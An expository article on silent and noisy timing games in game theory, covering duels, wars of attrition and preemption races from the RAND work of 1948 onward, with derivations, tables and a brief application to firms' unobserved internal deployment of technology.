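# Silent and Noisy Timing Games and the Unobservable Deployment of Technology

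## What timing games are, and what makes a move silent or noisy

A timing game is a contest in which each player's main choice is when to act. In the standard example, two marksmen with one bullet each walk toward each other. Each step improves their aim, which is a reason to wait, but also gives the opponent another chance to shoot first. A marksman who fires and misses has no bullet left and must keep walking.

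Alpern and Howard (2017), in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, place the first extensive work on such games at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, between 1948 and 1952. The mathematician David Blackwell took part. *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, a classroom exercise from 2003, reprints part of an interview in which he recalls that the group needed about a day to develop a theory of the duel. The idea of making the guns silent came next: "if you fire, the other fellow doesn't know, unless he's been hit." A duelist who hasn't been hit then can't tell whether the opponent has fired and missed or is still approaching with a bullet left.

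The question of what changes when nobody can hear the shots applies to more than guns. Yanovskaya's encyclopedia entry, *Game involving the choice of the moment of time*, includes competition for markets and advertising campaigns among the uses of the theory. Alpern and Howard describe in the same terms a research tournament in which each entrant picks how hard a problem to attempt, gets one try, and does not know what the others are attempting. Whoever solves the hardest problem wins, just as the marksman who hits from furthest away wins.

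### Accuracy, and the value of hearing a shot

In this literature, a duel is a timing game in which each player has a limited number of shots. A shot's accuracy, the probability that it hits, rises with time from zero or near zero, when the marksmen are far apart, to 1 at point-blank range. The analysis doesn't need physical units of distance or time. Alpern and Howard measure distance by the probability of missing, which is 1 at the far end of the field and 0 at point-blank range.

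The classroom exercise on Blackwell's work includes a version small enough to compute by hand. Each duelist chooses to fire after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds, and a shot after *i* seconds hits with probability *i*/6. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose the first player plans to fire at second 3 and the second player at second 2. The second player shoots first, hitting with probability 2/6 and missing with probability 4/6. If the guns are noisy, the first player hears the miss and waits until second 6, when a hit is certain. The first player's expected score is therefore −2/6 + 4/6, or one third. If the guns are silent, the first player doesn't know about the miss, fires at second 3 as planned, and hits only half the time. The expected score is then −2/6 + (4/6 × 3/6), which is zero. The plans and the accuracy are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether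 the first player can hear the missed shot.

Yanovskaya, in *Duel*, gives the general formulas. Let one player fire at time $x$ with accuracy $p(x)$, and let the opponent plan to fire at a later time $y$ with accuracy $q(y)$. If accuracy eventually reaches certainty, the expected score of the player who fires first is

$$p(x) - (1 - p(x)) \quad \text{in the noisy duel,}$$

$$p(x) - (1 - p(x))\,q(y) \quad \text{in the silent duel.}$$

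The opponent's planned time $y$ appears only in the second line. An opponent who hears a shot can drop the original plan and do whatever is best against an empty gun, so the plan no longer matters. If the shot is inaudible, the opponent keeps to the plan, so a player in a silent duel has to consider all of it, including the part that would come after the player's own shot.

A noisy move is one that rivals observe as soon as it is made, so they can respond to it, while a silent move is one they do not observe at the time. Kurisu defines the terms for each gun separately, so one player in a duel can have a noisy gun and the other a silent one. In other parts of economics, "noisy" often describes a blurred or error-prone signal, which is close to the opposite of a shot that everyone hears. "Slow or unreliable detection" is a safer name for that second meaning.

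A move can be silent because it is concealed or because it has to be planned far in advance. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, distinguish noisy from silent games by when players commit. In a noisy game, a player who intends to wait can watch the game until the last moment before committing, while in a silent game each player fixes a date at the outset, whatever the other does. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*, give film release dates and entry into high-tech markets as examples of silent timing. A film's opening is public, but studios have to settle their dates so long before that they see a rival's opening too late to respond, which for the purposes of the theory makes it much like a move they do not see.

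### Equilibrium and mixed strategies

A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. In a silent game, it can be a single date, because nothing happens during the game that would give a player reason to change it. In a noisy game, it must include a date for acting if nobody has acted yet and a response if somebody has.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. It need not be a good outcome for anyone.

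A game often has no equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player can gain by changing only their own, if every player must pick one definite action. An equilibrium may still exist if players can use mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with set probabilities. *Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where the loser pays the winner one unit. Someone who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, still loses a quarter of a unit per round on average to that opponent. Only playing each action with probability one third guarantees an average result of zero whatever the opponent does. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing, so the pair of plans is an equilibrium.

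In a timing game, each player chooses when to act, and a mixed strategy is a curve that gives, for each date, the probability that the player has acted by then. The curve may rise smoothly or jump, and a jump means that the player acts on that date with positive probability. In a duel, players mix because an opponent who could predict the exact moment of a shot could fire just before it. Steg (2015), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, adds a second reason. Equilibria with definite dates, where they exist, typically give otherwise identical players unequal payoffs depending on their roles, and the players would have to settle those roles before the game starts. Mixed strategies can avoid this by treating identical players the same way.

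The probabilities can also represent rivals' uncertainty about a launch date that a company's board chooses for definite reasons, so the board doesn't have to choose at random.

### Moving first and moving second

In a noisy game with two players, the strategic situation depends mostly on how two payoffs compare at each date. Steg calls the player who acts alone and first the leader, and the other the follower. The leader payoff is what a player gets by being first at that date. The follower payoff is what a player gets if the rival is first at that date and the player then makes the best reply. A third payoff applies if both act at once.

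In a war of attrition, the follower's payoff is higher than the leader's, so each player would like the other to go first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Two animals fight over prey, fighting harms both, and the first to give up loses. Economists use the game to study firms in a declining market. Suppose two firms each lose $1 million a month while both remain, and a firm left alone would earn $30 million over the rest of the market's life. If one firm quits after ten months, it has lost $10 million, and its rival ends up $20 million ahead. Each firm wants the other to leave first, but a firm that is going to leave first does better to leave in month one. Hendricks and colleagues include both features in their definition: following gives a higher payoff than leading at every date before the end, and the payoff from leading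 falls over time.

The follower payoff in this example depends on the exit being noisy. The survivor collects the $30 million only if it stays, and it has a reason to stay only if it learns that its rival has left. If it didn't notice the exit, it might well exit too a month later.

When the leader payoff is higher, each player wants to go first. This can lead to preemption, in which a player acts earlier than they would otherwise like so that a rival doesn't act before them. Park and Smith illustrate this with a game called grab-the-dollar. Two players watch a pot of money that grows by one unit each period. Either can take it at any time, leaving the other with nothing. Both would prefer a larger pot, but a player who waits for one risks the other taking it first. Without that risk, players would benefit from waiting. In a war of attrition, waiting itself hurts the players, and each is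 better off once the rival quits.

Ties matter in preemption games because both players may rush to move at the same moment. *Continuous-time Games of Timing* (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003) discusses a variant with a single dollar that does not grow, in which two players who grab it together each lose a dollar. The predicted behaviour depends on what one assumes about such a tie.

A duel resembles a preemption game, but Laraki and colleagues point out that shooting first does not guarantee winning. In a noisy duel, a marksman who is still far away would be glad to hear the opponent fire, since the shot will probably miss and leave the opponent defenceless. At close range, nobody would want to be second. The follower's payoff therefore starts above the leader's and falls below it as the two approach each other. In a silent duel, the follower has no single payoff at each date, because the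 result depends on when the follower had already planned to shoot.

Many other situations fit neither type. Park and Smith study games with more than two players, where the reward depends on a player's place in the order of moves. If later places always bring a larger reward, the game is a war of attrition; if they never do, it is a preemption game. A radio contest that gives its prize to the fifth caller is neither, because each caller wants exactly four others to call first. Guests who prefer to arrive fashionably late face something similar. Laraki and colleagues note that two firms competing to patent or introduce a new technology have a motive to preempt each other and also a motive to wait, since the likely payoff, and presumably the quality of the product, improves with time.

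### Three things a rival may not know

Whether a move is silent depends only on whether a rival can tell that it has been made. The rival may also not know how ready the other side is, or whether the move is worth making at all, but these are separate matters. Much confusion about "secrecy" in competition comes from treating them as the same.

In the classic silent duel, both marksmen know how accurate each of them is at every distance and what a hit is worth. The only thing hidden from each is whether the other has fired.

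A player's readiness can be secret even when its moves are public. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) study races in which competitors improve their innovations over time and keep them secret until they patent them. Patenting is a noisy move, but only the firm itself knows about its earlier progress. *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty* models a duel in which both guns are audible, but Red can see Blue from the start, while Blue detects Red only at some random distance. Until then, Blue does not know how far apart they are or, therefore, how accurate either side's shot would be. Red is never told when Blue has detected it.

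Two oil companies with neighbouring plots are an example of the third kind. Each can see the other's drilling rig and knows that the other has the crew and the money to drill, but neither knows whether there is oil. A rival's move, or its result, can be evidence about whether there is oil, so each company has a reason to let the other drill first.

The three can also be hidden together. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* models two players who can pay to investigate whether a risky action is better than a safe one. Being first to take the risky action carries an advantage, and neither player can observe the other's investigation or choice. The paper's examples include market entry and races for priority in research.

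The distinction affects what a player can infer from seeing no move. In an ordinary noisy duel, a player who has heard no shot knows that the opponent still has the bullet. In a patent race with secret progress, the lack of a filing might mean that the rival is far behind or that it has something good and is improving it, and the relative likelihood of the two changes as time passes. If moves are silent as well, the rival may already have acted. When the value of a move is uncertain, a silent move can also hide information about that value. An oil company that drilled in secret, for example, would hide from its neighbour both the well and what it revealed about the oil.

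A product launch is a noisy move because competitors can buy the product, test it, and bring forward or delay their own launches in response. Use inside a company can be silent. A firm can benefit from using a new technology in its own research or engineering while its rivals keep to plans they made without knowing about it. AI companies do this with unreleased models, a practice called internal deployment. Rivals who assume that the firm first used the technology at launch will date the move too late. A decision to stop can also be silent. In the race that *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models, a firm that has had no news of its rival may be unable to tell whether the rival is still racing or has stopped undetected, and it cannot respond to restraint it does not know about.

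## 1948–1959: the noisy duel and the silent duel are solved

Blackwell came to duels from statistics. Amstat News (2020), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, traces his interest in that subject to a 1945 lecture by the statistician Abe Girshick. Blackwell thought a theorem in the lecture was false and sent Girshick a counterexample. The counterexample was wrong, but Girshick invited him to lunch. They worked together for about a dozen years, partly at RAND.

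In *An Oral History with David Blackwell* (2003), Blackwell recalled that summer visitors to RAND could help the permanent staff with their problems or find their own. Almost any problem about conflict suited RAND, and a duel is one of the simplest conflicts. He counted duels as one of the two most significant things he worked on there.

The results first appeared as internal memoranda. *Equilibria of a two-person non-zerosum noisy game of timing* (Pitchik, 1981) dates Blackwell's memorandum on the silent duel to 1948 and one on the noisy duel to 1949. This seems to be the reverse of the order he remembered, but the 1949 memorandum allows accuracy to fall as well as rise, so it probably extends a simpler solution that the group already had. *M. A. Girshick*, RAND's list of his reports, includes a 1949 generalisation of the silent duel. In 1950 the mathematician Irving Glicksberg added a noisy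 duel between players of unequal worth.

Other memoranda modeled air combat more directly. *A Bomber-Fighter Duel* (Bellman and Blackwell, 1949) studied a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacking a bomber that defends itself by firing now and then. *The Duel with Time of Flight Not Zero* (Quade, 1949) dropped the assumption that shots arrive instantly. Blackwell said half a century later that he knew of no practical applications of the work on duels.

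Some of the memoranda stayed classified for years, so most readers learned the theory from other sources. Blackwell and Girshick published a book on games and statistical decisions in 1954. The mathematician Samuel Karlin collected the results on timing games in a 1959 textbook. Alpern and Howard say the solution of the classic silent duel was published there.

### The noisy duel

In a one-bullet noisy duel, the first shot settles everything, since a player who hears a miss can wait for a sure hit.

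Ha, whose thesis draws mainly on Karlin, calls the players Alice and Bob. Let Alice's accuracy at time $t$ be $p(t)$ and Bob's be $q(t)$, and suppose both players know both. If Alice fires first at time $t$, she wins with probability $p(t)$ and otherwise loses, so her expected score is $2p(t) - 1$. If Bob fires first at that time, her expected score is $1 - 2q(t)$. The score from firing first rises as the two approach each other, and the score from letting Bob fire first falls. They are equal when

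$$p(t) + q(t) = 1.$$

In the noisy duel, both players should fire when their accuracies sum to 1, which can be later than intuition suggests. Suppose Alice's accuracy has reached 1/2 and Bob's only 3/10. Alice would win with probability 1/2 if she fired now, but with probability 7/10 if Bob did, so she should wait. Once the accuracies are 3/5 and 2/5, she wins with probability 3/5 whichever of them fires first, and waiting longer would let Bob fire just before her with a better chance of hitting than he has now.

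To check that this is an equilibrium, call the moment $t^*$ and suppose Alice plans to fire then unless she hears Bob fire first. If Bob fires earlier, his aim is worse than at $t^*$, so Alice's expected score is higher than $1 - 2q(t^*)$. If he plans to fire later, her expected score is $2p(t^*) - 1$, and if they fire together, it is $p(t^*) - q(t^*)$. These three expressions are equal because the accuracies at $t^*$ sum to one, so Bob cannot push her expected score below this number. The same argument from Bob's side shows that she cannot raise it above this number. Game theorists call this number the value of the game.

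With equal accuracies, both players fire at accuracy 1/2 and the value is zero. Ha also works out a case in which Bob is nearsighted, with accuracy $t^2$ against Alice's $t$. The condition becomes $t + t^2 = 1$, so both fire at about $t = 0.62$ instead of 0.5, and the value to Alice is about 0.24. Although Alice is the better shot, she waits longer than she would against an equal opponent, because Bob is less dangerous early on.

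### Why no single date works in silence

In the silent duel between equally accurate players, the accuracy $a$ is a convenient measure of time, so "firing at 1/2" means firing when a shot has an even chance of hitting.

Suppose Alice plans to fire at $a$ and Bob works this out. He can fire a hair sooner. He hits with probability very close to $a$, and if he misses, Alice has heard nothing and fires as planned. Bob's expected score is therefore close to

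$$a - (1 - a)a = a^2,$$

which is above zero for any $a$ worth considering. Against the noisy-duel plan of firing at 1/2, he wins about half the time and loses a quarter, and the remaining quarter are draws. If Alice instead fires at the very start, where she is sure to miss, Bob simply waits until he is sure to hit. The two players are in identical positions, so the value of the game is zero, and a good plan has to hold the opponent to zero. No single date does.

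The argument depends on the opponent being able to fire slightly sooner. In the six-second duel from *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, second 3 is a safe date to fire even when the duel is silent. An opponent who fires at second 2 instead gives up a sixth in accuracy and only breaks even. If accuracy rises in equal steps smaller than a sixth, firing one step earlier gives the opponent an advantage, and no date is safe.

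### Solving the silent duel

A player who must be unpredictable has to choose the firing time at random, and the problem is to find the right probabilities. Suppose Bob draws his firing accuracy from a density $f(a)$ that runs from a lowest accuracy $\ell$ up to 1. The area under the density between two accuracies is the probability that he fires between them.

Two features of the solution follow without calculation. Bob cannot fire at any single accuracy below 1 with positive probability, because Alice would then fire just before it. The range of accuracies at which he might fire must also extend to 1, because if he were certain to have fired by some earlier point, Alice would do better to wait for a sure hit than to fire at that point.

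Suppose Alice fires at accuracy $b$. Her expected score against a shot that Bob takes at accuracy $a$ is

$$b - a - ab \quad \text{if Bob fires first } (a < b),$$

$$b - a + ab \quad \text{if Alice fires first } (a > b).$$

The product $ab$ is the probability that both shots would hit. The order of the shots matters only in that case, and whoever fires first wins.

Next, average over Bob's possible shots. Let $m$ be his average accuracy when he fires, and let $H(b)$ be the probability that he takes his shot before $b$ and that it is a hit:

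$$H(b) = \int_{\ell}^{b} a f(a)\,da.$$

Alice's expected score from firing at $b$ is then

$$U(b) = b - m - bH(b) + b\,(m - H(b)).$$

Both players use the same density in a symmetric equilibrium. Alice will mix over a range of dates only if she does equally well at all of them, since otherwise she would drop the worse ones. Economists call this an indifference condition. Because the game is symmetric, the common score must be zero. Setting $U(b) = 0$ and solving for $H$ gives

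$$H(b) = \frac{1 + m}{2} - \frac{m}{2b}.$$

The left-hand side accumulates $a f(a)$, so differentiating both sides with respect to $b$ gives $b f(b) = m/(2b^2)$, and hence

$$f(b) = \frac{m}{2b^3}.$$

The two ends of the range fix the remaining unknowns. At $b = 1$ Bob has certainly fired, so $H(1) = m$, and the equation for $H$ gives $m = 1/2$. At $b = \ell$ he has not yet started, so $H(\ell) = 0$, which gives $\ell = m/(1 + m) = 1/3$. The solution is

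$$f(a) = \frac{1}{4a^3} \quad \text{for } \tfrac{1}{3} \le a \le 1,$$

and zero below 1/3. Ha reaches the same density by a longer route, and Alpern and Howard have it too.

It remains to check that the total probability is one:

$$\int_{1/3}^{1} \frac{da}{4a^3} = \frac{9}{8} - \frac{1}{8} = 1.$$

If Alice fires anywhere between 1/3 and 1, her expected score is exactly zero by construction. If she fires at some $b$ below 1/3, Bob has not fired yet, so $H(b)$ is zero and her expected score is $(3b - 1)/2$, which is negative. If she fires at 1/4, for instance, she loses an eighth of a point on average. No firing date gives her more than zero, so neither player can gain by changing plan.

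*On Games of Timing*, a RAND report on symmetric games of this kind, proves that the solution is unique and is either a density from some point up to the end, as here, or such a density combined with a positive probability of acting at the start.

The second shape appears when the duel begins at close range. Ha solves the case in which neither player can fire until accuracy has reached some level above 1/3, as if both had to reload first. If accuracy starts at 0.4, each player fires at once with probability 62.5%, and otherwise waits until accuracy reaches 0.5 and then fires at a random time drawn from the usual density. If accuracy starts at 1/2 or above, both always fire immediately.

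### What silence changes

The solution shows how silence affects timing. The probability that a player has fired by the time accuracy reaches $a$ is $9/8 - 1/(8a^2)$, and the silent-duel figures below are calculated from this formula. They count all planned shots, including those a player never takes because the opponent hits him first.

| Equal accuracies, one bullet each | Noisy duel | Silent duel |
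|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy at which anyone fires | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Average accuracy of a player's shot | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Median accuracy of a player's shot | 1/2 | about 0.45 |
| Share of shots before accuracy 1/2 | none | 62.5% |
| Average accuracy of the earlier of the two shots | 1/2 | about 0.42 |

The average firing time is the same in the silent duel as in the noisy one, but in the silent duel the times are spread unevenly around it. Most shots come somewhat early, between 1/3 and 1/2, and a minority come much later. About one in ten comes after accuracy has passed 3/4. A player who fires late is gambling that the opponent has already fired and missed.

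An observer would still think the silent duel was faster, because the first shot comes at the earlier of two random times, which falls before accuracy reaches 1/2 about 86% of the time. Whether silence speeds up a duel therefore depends on whether one measures when a typical player fires or when the first shot is fired.

The statement about averages concerns accuracy, and the average firing time can differ between the two duels. If accuracy improves slowly and then quickly, as $t^2$, the noisy shot comes at time 0.707 and the silent shot slightly earlier, at 0.699 on average. If accuracy improves quickly and then slowly, as $\sqrt{t}$, the noisy shot comes at 0.25 and the silent shot slightly later, at about 0.275 on average. These results apply to two equally skilled players who either both hear each other's shots or both do not. Duels in which only one side hears, or in which many players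 compete, need separate solutions.

### Several silent bullets

A player with more than one bullet can miss and still fire again, so it makes sense to risk an early shot. The player must decide how early to fire and how many bullets to save. Rodrigo Restrepo, a student of Karlin's, worked on this problem in his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Decisions with Applications to Tactical Problems* (1955), and in 1957 published a solution for any number of bullets on each side and any pair of steadily rising accuracies.

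The 1957 paper later became hard to find. *Silent Duels Parsing the Construction* (Kun, 2019) explains it step by step on a mathematics blog. Kun had bought the volume from a dealer who acquired old proceedings from the Bell Laboratories library. He was looking for it because of a colleague's problem, in which traders race to fetch a government data release that appears at a slightly uncertain time around six in the morning, and the server allows each trader six requests a minute. A request made too early is wasted, and Kun saw that the problem closely resembles a silent duel with six bullets.

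Restrepo's solution divides the duel into consecutive intervals, one for each of a player's bullets. The player fires exactly one bullet at a random moment in each interval, and none before the first interval. The method computes the intervals backwards from the last bullet.

Take two equally accurate players with two bullets each. Suppose both have fired once and missed by the time accuracy reaches 1/3. Each then has one bullet left, so the rest of the contest is the one-bullet silent duel solved above, and it is worth zero to both. The first bullets therefore face the same indifference condition as before. The only change is that their interval has to end at 1/3 instead of 1. Writing $u$ for the upper end of an interval and setting $H(u) = m$ gives

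$$m = \frac{u}{1 + u}, \qquad \frac{1}{\ell} = \frac{1}{u} + 2.$$

For $u = 1/3$, the interval starts at $\ell = 1/5$, the density is $1/(8a^3)$, and the first bullet hits with probability 1/4 on average. Each additional bullet adds 2 to the denominators of the starting accuracy and the average hit probability, which gives the pattern in Restrepo's symmetric example. With four bullets each, the players start firing at accuracy 1/9, and the later intervals begin at 1/7, 1/5 and 1/3. The four shots hit with average probabilities of 1/8, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2. A player with several bullets thus fires most of them at poor odds in a short stretch of the approach and keeps the last one for the long stretch where aim is good.

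Unequal players are harder, because their intervals overlap. Let the opponent's accuracy be $Q(t)$ and the opponent's intervals start at times $b_1, b_2$ and so on. Within each interval, Restrepo's density for a player with accuracy $P(t)$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{b_j > t} \bigl[1 - Q(b_j)\bigr]\,\frac{Q'(t)}{Q(t)^2\,P(t)}.$$

The fraction generalises $1/a^3$. For given levels of accuracy, it is larger when the opponent's aim is improving quickly, because delay is most dangerous then. The product has one factor for each interval the opponent has not yet begun, so when the opponent begins one, a factor drops out and the density jumps upwards.

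Kun (2022) sets out the computation:

1. Find a provisional start for each player's last interval from an equation like the one that gave 1/3 above.
2. Keep the later of the two starts. Discard the other and calculate it again, because the start just kept adds a factor to the opponent's density.
3. Work backwards in this way until every bullet has its interval.
4. Compare the starts of the two players' first intervals. They have to coincide, because a player who alone might fire during some early stretch would face no danger in it and would do better to wait.
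5. If they do not coincide, let the player whose first interval starts too early hold the last bullet, with some probability, until a hit is certain. Raise that probability and repeat the calculation until the two starts meet.

For two bullets against one, with equal accuracies, the calculation can be done by hand. Neither player fires before accuracy reaches 0.28. The player with two bullets fires the first by 0.46 and the second after that. With probability 27%, this player keeps the second bullet until the very end, hoping that the opponent has already fired their only shot. The opponent may fire at any point from 0.28 on, with a probability density that almost doubles at 0.46. The value of the game to the player with two bullets is about 0.31.

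The same contest with noisy guns is worth slightly more to that player. If the better-armed player fires first at accuracy $a$, a miss leaves the two level with one bullet each, so the expected score is $a$. If the opponent fires first at that accuracy, a miss means the better-armed player wins for certain, so the expected score is $1 - 2a$. These are equal at $a = 1/3$, and the value is 1/3. The value is slightly lower with silent guns because the better-armed player can't hear when the opponent has run out of bullets.

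Larger cases need a computer, and the construction is awkward even with one. Kun found that Restrepo's instructions go wrong if the two starts in step 2 are equal, in which case both must be kept. Kun's general program still failed its first serious test, and he published it unfinished.

Shapley (1949), in *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing*, proved that certain duels need no mixed strategies when players can vary their rate of fire continuously instead of firing separate shots. A later paper, *Duels with Continuous Firing*, solves the symmetric silent version and finds nonrandom optimal plans. The same plans solve the noisy version, because an opponent who can predict a player's whole schedule of fire learns nothing new by hearing it. Silence matters in the classic duel because each player has only a few shots, and a single shot can change the opponent's best move.

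## 1959–2017: duels with one-sided hearing, unreliable hearing and many rivals

In the noisy duel and the silent duel, the two sides hear equally well, so equally accurate players have equal prospects. Suppose instead that only Alice's gun has a silencer, so she hears Bob fire but he doesn't hear her. Karlin and another game theorist, Melvin Dresher, both described this duel in their textbooks for players of equal accuracy. Its value measures how much a player gains from being the only one who can fire unheard.

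### One silent gun

Let Alice plan to fire at accuracy $x$ and Bob at accuracy $y$. Her expected score is

$$x - y + xy \quad \text{if she fires first } (x < y),$$

$$1 - 2y \quad \text{if he fires first } (y < x).$$

The first line is the silent-duel score and the second the noisy-duel score, because only Alice can hear a miss.

Alice could guarantee herself a score of zero by firing at 1/2. To do better she has to be unpredictable. Suppose she draws her firing accuracy from a density $f$ that runs from $a$ up to 1. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that she has fired by $y$, and $H(y)$ the probability that she has fired by then and hit. If Bob fires at $y$, her expected score is

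$$V(y) = (1 - 2y)(1 - F(y)) + (1 + y)H(y) - yF(y).$$

Bob's indifference condition requires $V$ to be constant between $a$ and 1. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$(y^2 + 2y - 1)\,f(y) = 2 - F(y) - H(y).$$

The right-hand side falls at the rate $(1 + y)f(y)$, which turns this into a differential equation with the solution

$$f(y) = \frac{C}{(y^2 + 2y - 1)^{3/2}}, \qquad 2 - F(y) - H(y) = \frac{C}{(y^2 + 2y - 1)^{1/2}}.$$

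The two ends of the range fix $C$ and $a$. At $y = a$ Alice has not fired, so $F$ and $H$ are zero, $C = 2\sqrt{a^2 + 2a - 1}$, and her score is $1 - 2a$. At $y = 1$ she has certainly fired, and her score is $2H(1) - 1$. The two scores must be equal, so $H(1) = 1 - a$ and $C = a\sqrt{2}$. Equating the two expressions for $C$ gives

$$a^2 + 4a - 2 = 0, \qquad a = \sqrt{6} - 2 \approx 0.449.$$

The value of the game to Alice is $1 - 2a = 5 - 2\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.101.

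Teraoka (2012), in *決闘のゲーム理論*, a Japanese survey of the game theory of duels, gives the same starting point, density and numerical value, though the printed formula for the value omits the 2 in front of the root. The survey also gives Bob's plan, in which he has an 82% chance of drawing the time of his shot from the same density as Alice and an 18% chance of holding his fire until he cannot miss. The figures for the mixed duel below follow from these two plans and, as before, include planned shots that a player may not live to take.

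| Equal accuracies, one bullet each | Both guns noisy | Only Alice's gun silent | Both guns silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy at which anyone fires | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Average accuracy of Alice's shot | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average accuracy of Bob's shot | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Average accuracy of the earlier shot | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Value to Alice | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

On a scale from −1 to 1, a value of 0.10 means that Alice's chance of winning is ten percentage points higher than her chance of losing. This is a modest advantage, about a third of what a second bullet is worth against an opponent who has only one.

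Silencing only one gun hardly changes when the first shot comes. Bob, whose gun is noisy, has a strong reason to wait, because a miss that Alice hears is fatal to him, and his caution lets her wait too. The first shot comes clearly sooner only when both guns are silent. Yet if the players could choose their guns openly before the duel, each would want a silencer whatever the other had. Alice gains 0.10 by fitting one if Bob's gun is noisy, and avoids losing 0.10 if his is silent. When both fit silencers, neither has an advantage, and the first shot comes earlier than with two noisy guns.

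For many years the only solved case was the one in which both players have the same accuracy, rising at a constant rate. Styszynski (1974) and Teraoka (1981) solved the duel for arbitrary accuracies. The value keeps the form $1 - 2A_2(a)$, where $A_2(a)$ is the noisy player's accuracy when the firing starts. Whatever the accuracies, only the noisy player has a positive probability of saving the bullet for the very end. Styszynski's solution also covers a silent player with any number of bullets against a noisy player with one. In 2012 Teraoka still described the general problem as largely open.

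### Shots that a rival may or may not hear

In Teraoka's *A Single-Bullet Duel with Uncertain Information Available to the Duelists* (1979), each player has a gun that is silent with some probability and noisy otherwise, and neither player is told which. The model also describes unreliable detection, because the mathematics is the same if every gun is noisy but the opponent sometimes fails to hear it.

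Take two equally accurate players whose shots each go unheard with probability $p$. A player who waits until the end hits for certain if still alive, and so scores $1 - 2m$ against an opponent whose shots have average accuracy $m$. By symmetry the score must be zero, so $m$ is 1/2 however well the players hear. A player who fires at the lowest accuracy in use, $\ell$, scores $2\ell - 1$ if the opponent would hear a miss and $(3\ell - 1)/2$ if not. Weighting these by $1 - p$ and $p$ and setting the total to zero gives

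$$\ell = \frac{2 - p}{4 - p}.$$

The point at which firing starts falls smoothly from 1/2, when every shot is audible, to 1/3, when none is. If half the shots go unheard, firing starts at 3/7, or about 0.43. If one in ten goes unheard, it starts at 0.49, so occasionally missing a shot barely changes the noisy duel.

If only Alice's shots can go unheard, each with probability $p$, Teraoka's formulas reduce to $p\,a^2 + 4a = 2$, where $a$ is the accuracy at which firing starts. Her advantage is again $1 - 2a$. A silencer that works half the time gives her an advantage of 0.056, slightly more than half of what a perfect one gives. In all these cases the opponent hears a shot immediately or never, so they do not cover shots heard after a delay.

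The uncertainty can also concern the opponent instead of the shot. In Sweat's *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty*, Blue may not yet have seen Red. Bednarz, Muench and colleagues (2019), in *Games of Timing with Detection Uncertainty and Numerical Estimates*, applied a similar idea to a vehicle that has to cross terrain while an adversary tries to stop it with an obstacle. In their first example, the game is worth −0.047 to the vehicle if both sides see each other throughout, −0.057 if the vehicle has to detect the adversary before it can act, and −0.061 if the adversary has to detect the vehicle too. Bednarz and colleagues explain that the vehicle does worse in the last case, even though the extra handicap falls on the adversary, because a vehicle that has spotted its opponent no longer knows whether the opponent has spotted it.

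The best timing in this model is sensitive to the payoffs. In the first example, when only the vehicle is uncertain, the adversary acts at the start, before the vehicle can have seen anything. Changing one number in the payoffs makes the adversary wait until the last moment with probability 84%.

### A rival who may have no bullet

Teraoka's *Noisy duel with uncertain existence of the shot* (1976) studies a duel in which neither player knows whether either gun is loaded. Each player plans as if their own is loaded.

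This removes the simple solution of the noisy duel. Suppose both players plan to fire at accuracy 1/2. Alice can do better by waiting a little longer. If Bob has a bullet, she is no worse off, because his shot is as likely to miss as to hit, and after a miss she can wait until she is certain to hit. If she hears nothing at 1/2, she knows that his gun is empty and can also wait until she is certain to hit. Since Bob can reason in the same way, both players have to randomize when they fire, even though they would hear every shot.

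Let each gun be loaded with probability $q$, independently of the other, and let the players be equally accurate. The indifference conditions then give

$$\ell_{\text{noisy}} = \frac{1 + q^2}{(1 + q)^2}, \qquad \ell_{\text{silent}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2q}$$

for the accuracy at which firing starts. If each gun has an even chance of being loaded, the players start at 0.56 in the noisy duel and at 0.50 in the silent one. The average accuracy of a shot is $1/(1 + q)$ in both, here 2/3. Doubt about whether a rival can act at all therefore makes players wait, and silence again spreads the shots out without moving their average.

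Teraoka (1981), in *Silent-Noisy Duel with Uncertain Existence of the Shot*, solved the version in which only one gun is silent. Here too, a lower chance that either player has a bullet never makes firing start earlier and can delay it. As both probabilities approach 1, the solution approaches that of the duel in which both players are certain to have a bullet, which has a value of 0.101.

### A contest in which secrecy gives no advantage

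In *Silent-noisy marksmanship contest with random termination* (1986), Teraoka found that the advantage of being the only silent player disappears in a closely related game. The players shoot at their own targets instead of at each other, and the first to hit wins a prize. The contest may end at any moment, which gives both players a reason to hurry.

The result holds even without the random ending. It depends on how the game scores the case in which both players miss. In a duel, that case is a draw, halfway between winning and losing. A duelist who has missed can therefore still get a draw, and silence makes this more likely, because an opponent who didn't hear the shot will fire as planned and may miss too. In the contest, a player who has missed gets nothing whether or not the rival later hits, so concealing the miss cannot help.

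Saito and Dohi (2015) give the payoffs in *Stochastic Marksmanship Contest Games with Random Termination*. Let $K(t)$ be the probability that the contest is still running at time $t$ and that a shot fired then hits. In the relevant equilibrium, each player's expected prize is $K(a)$, where $a$ is the time at which firing may start, because a player who fires at $a$ is sure to be first. Players with equal accuracy therefore have equal expected prizes, even though only one can hear the other.

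Suppose accuracy and the chance that the contest has ended both rise evenly from 0 to 1. Each player's expected payoff is 0.1875 if one gun is noisy and 0.176 if both are silent. A player who hears the other miss can stop hurrying and wait for the best moment, so the two together win the prize more often, and in equilibrium the player with the noisy gun shares the gain. Saito and Dohi also compared two noisy guns with two silent ones for several pairs of unequal accuracies, and both players did better with noisy guns in every case.

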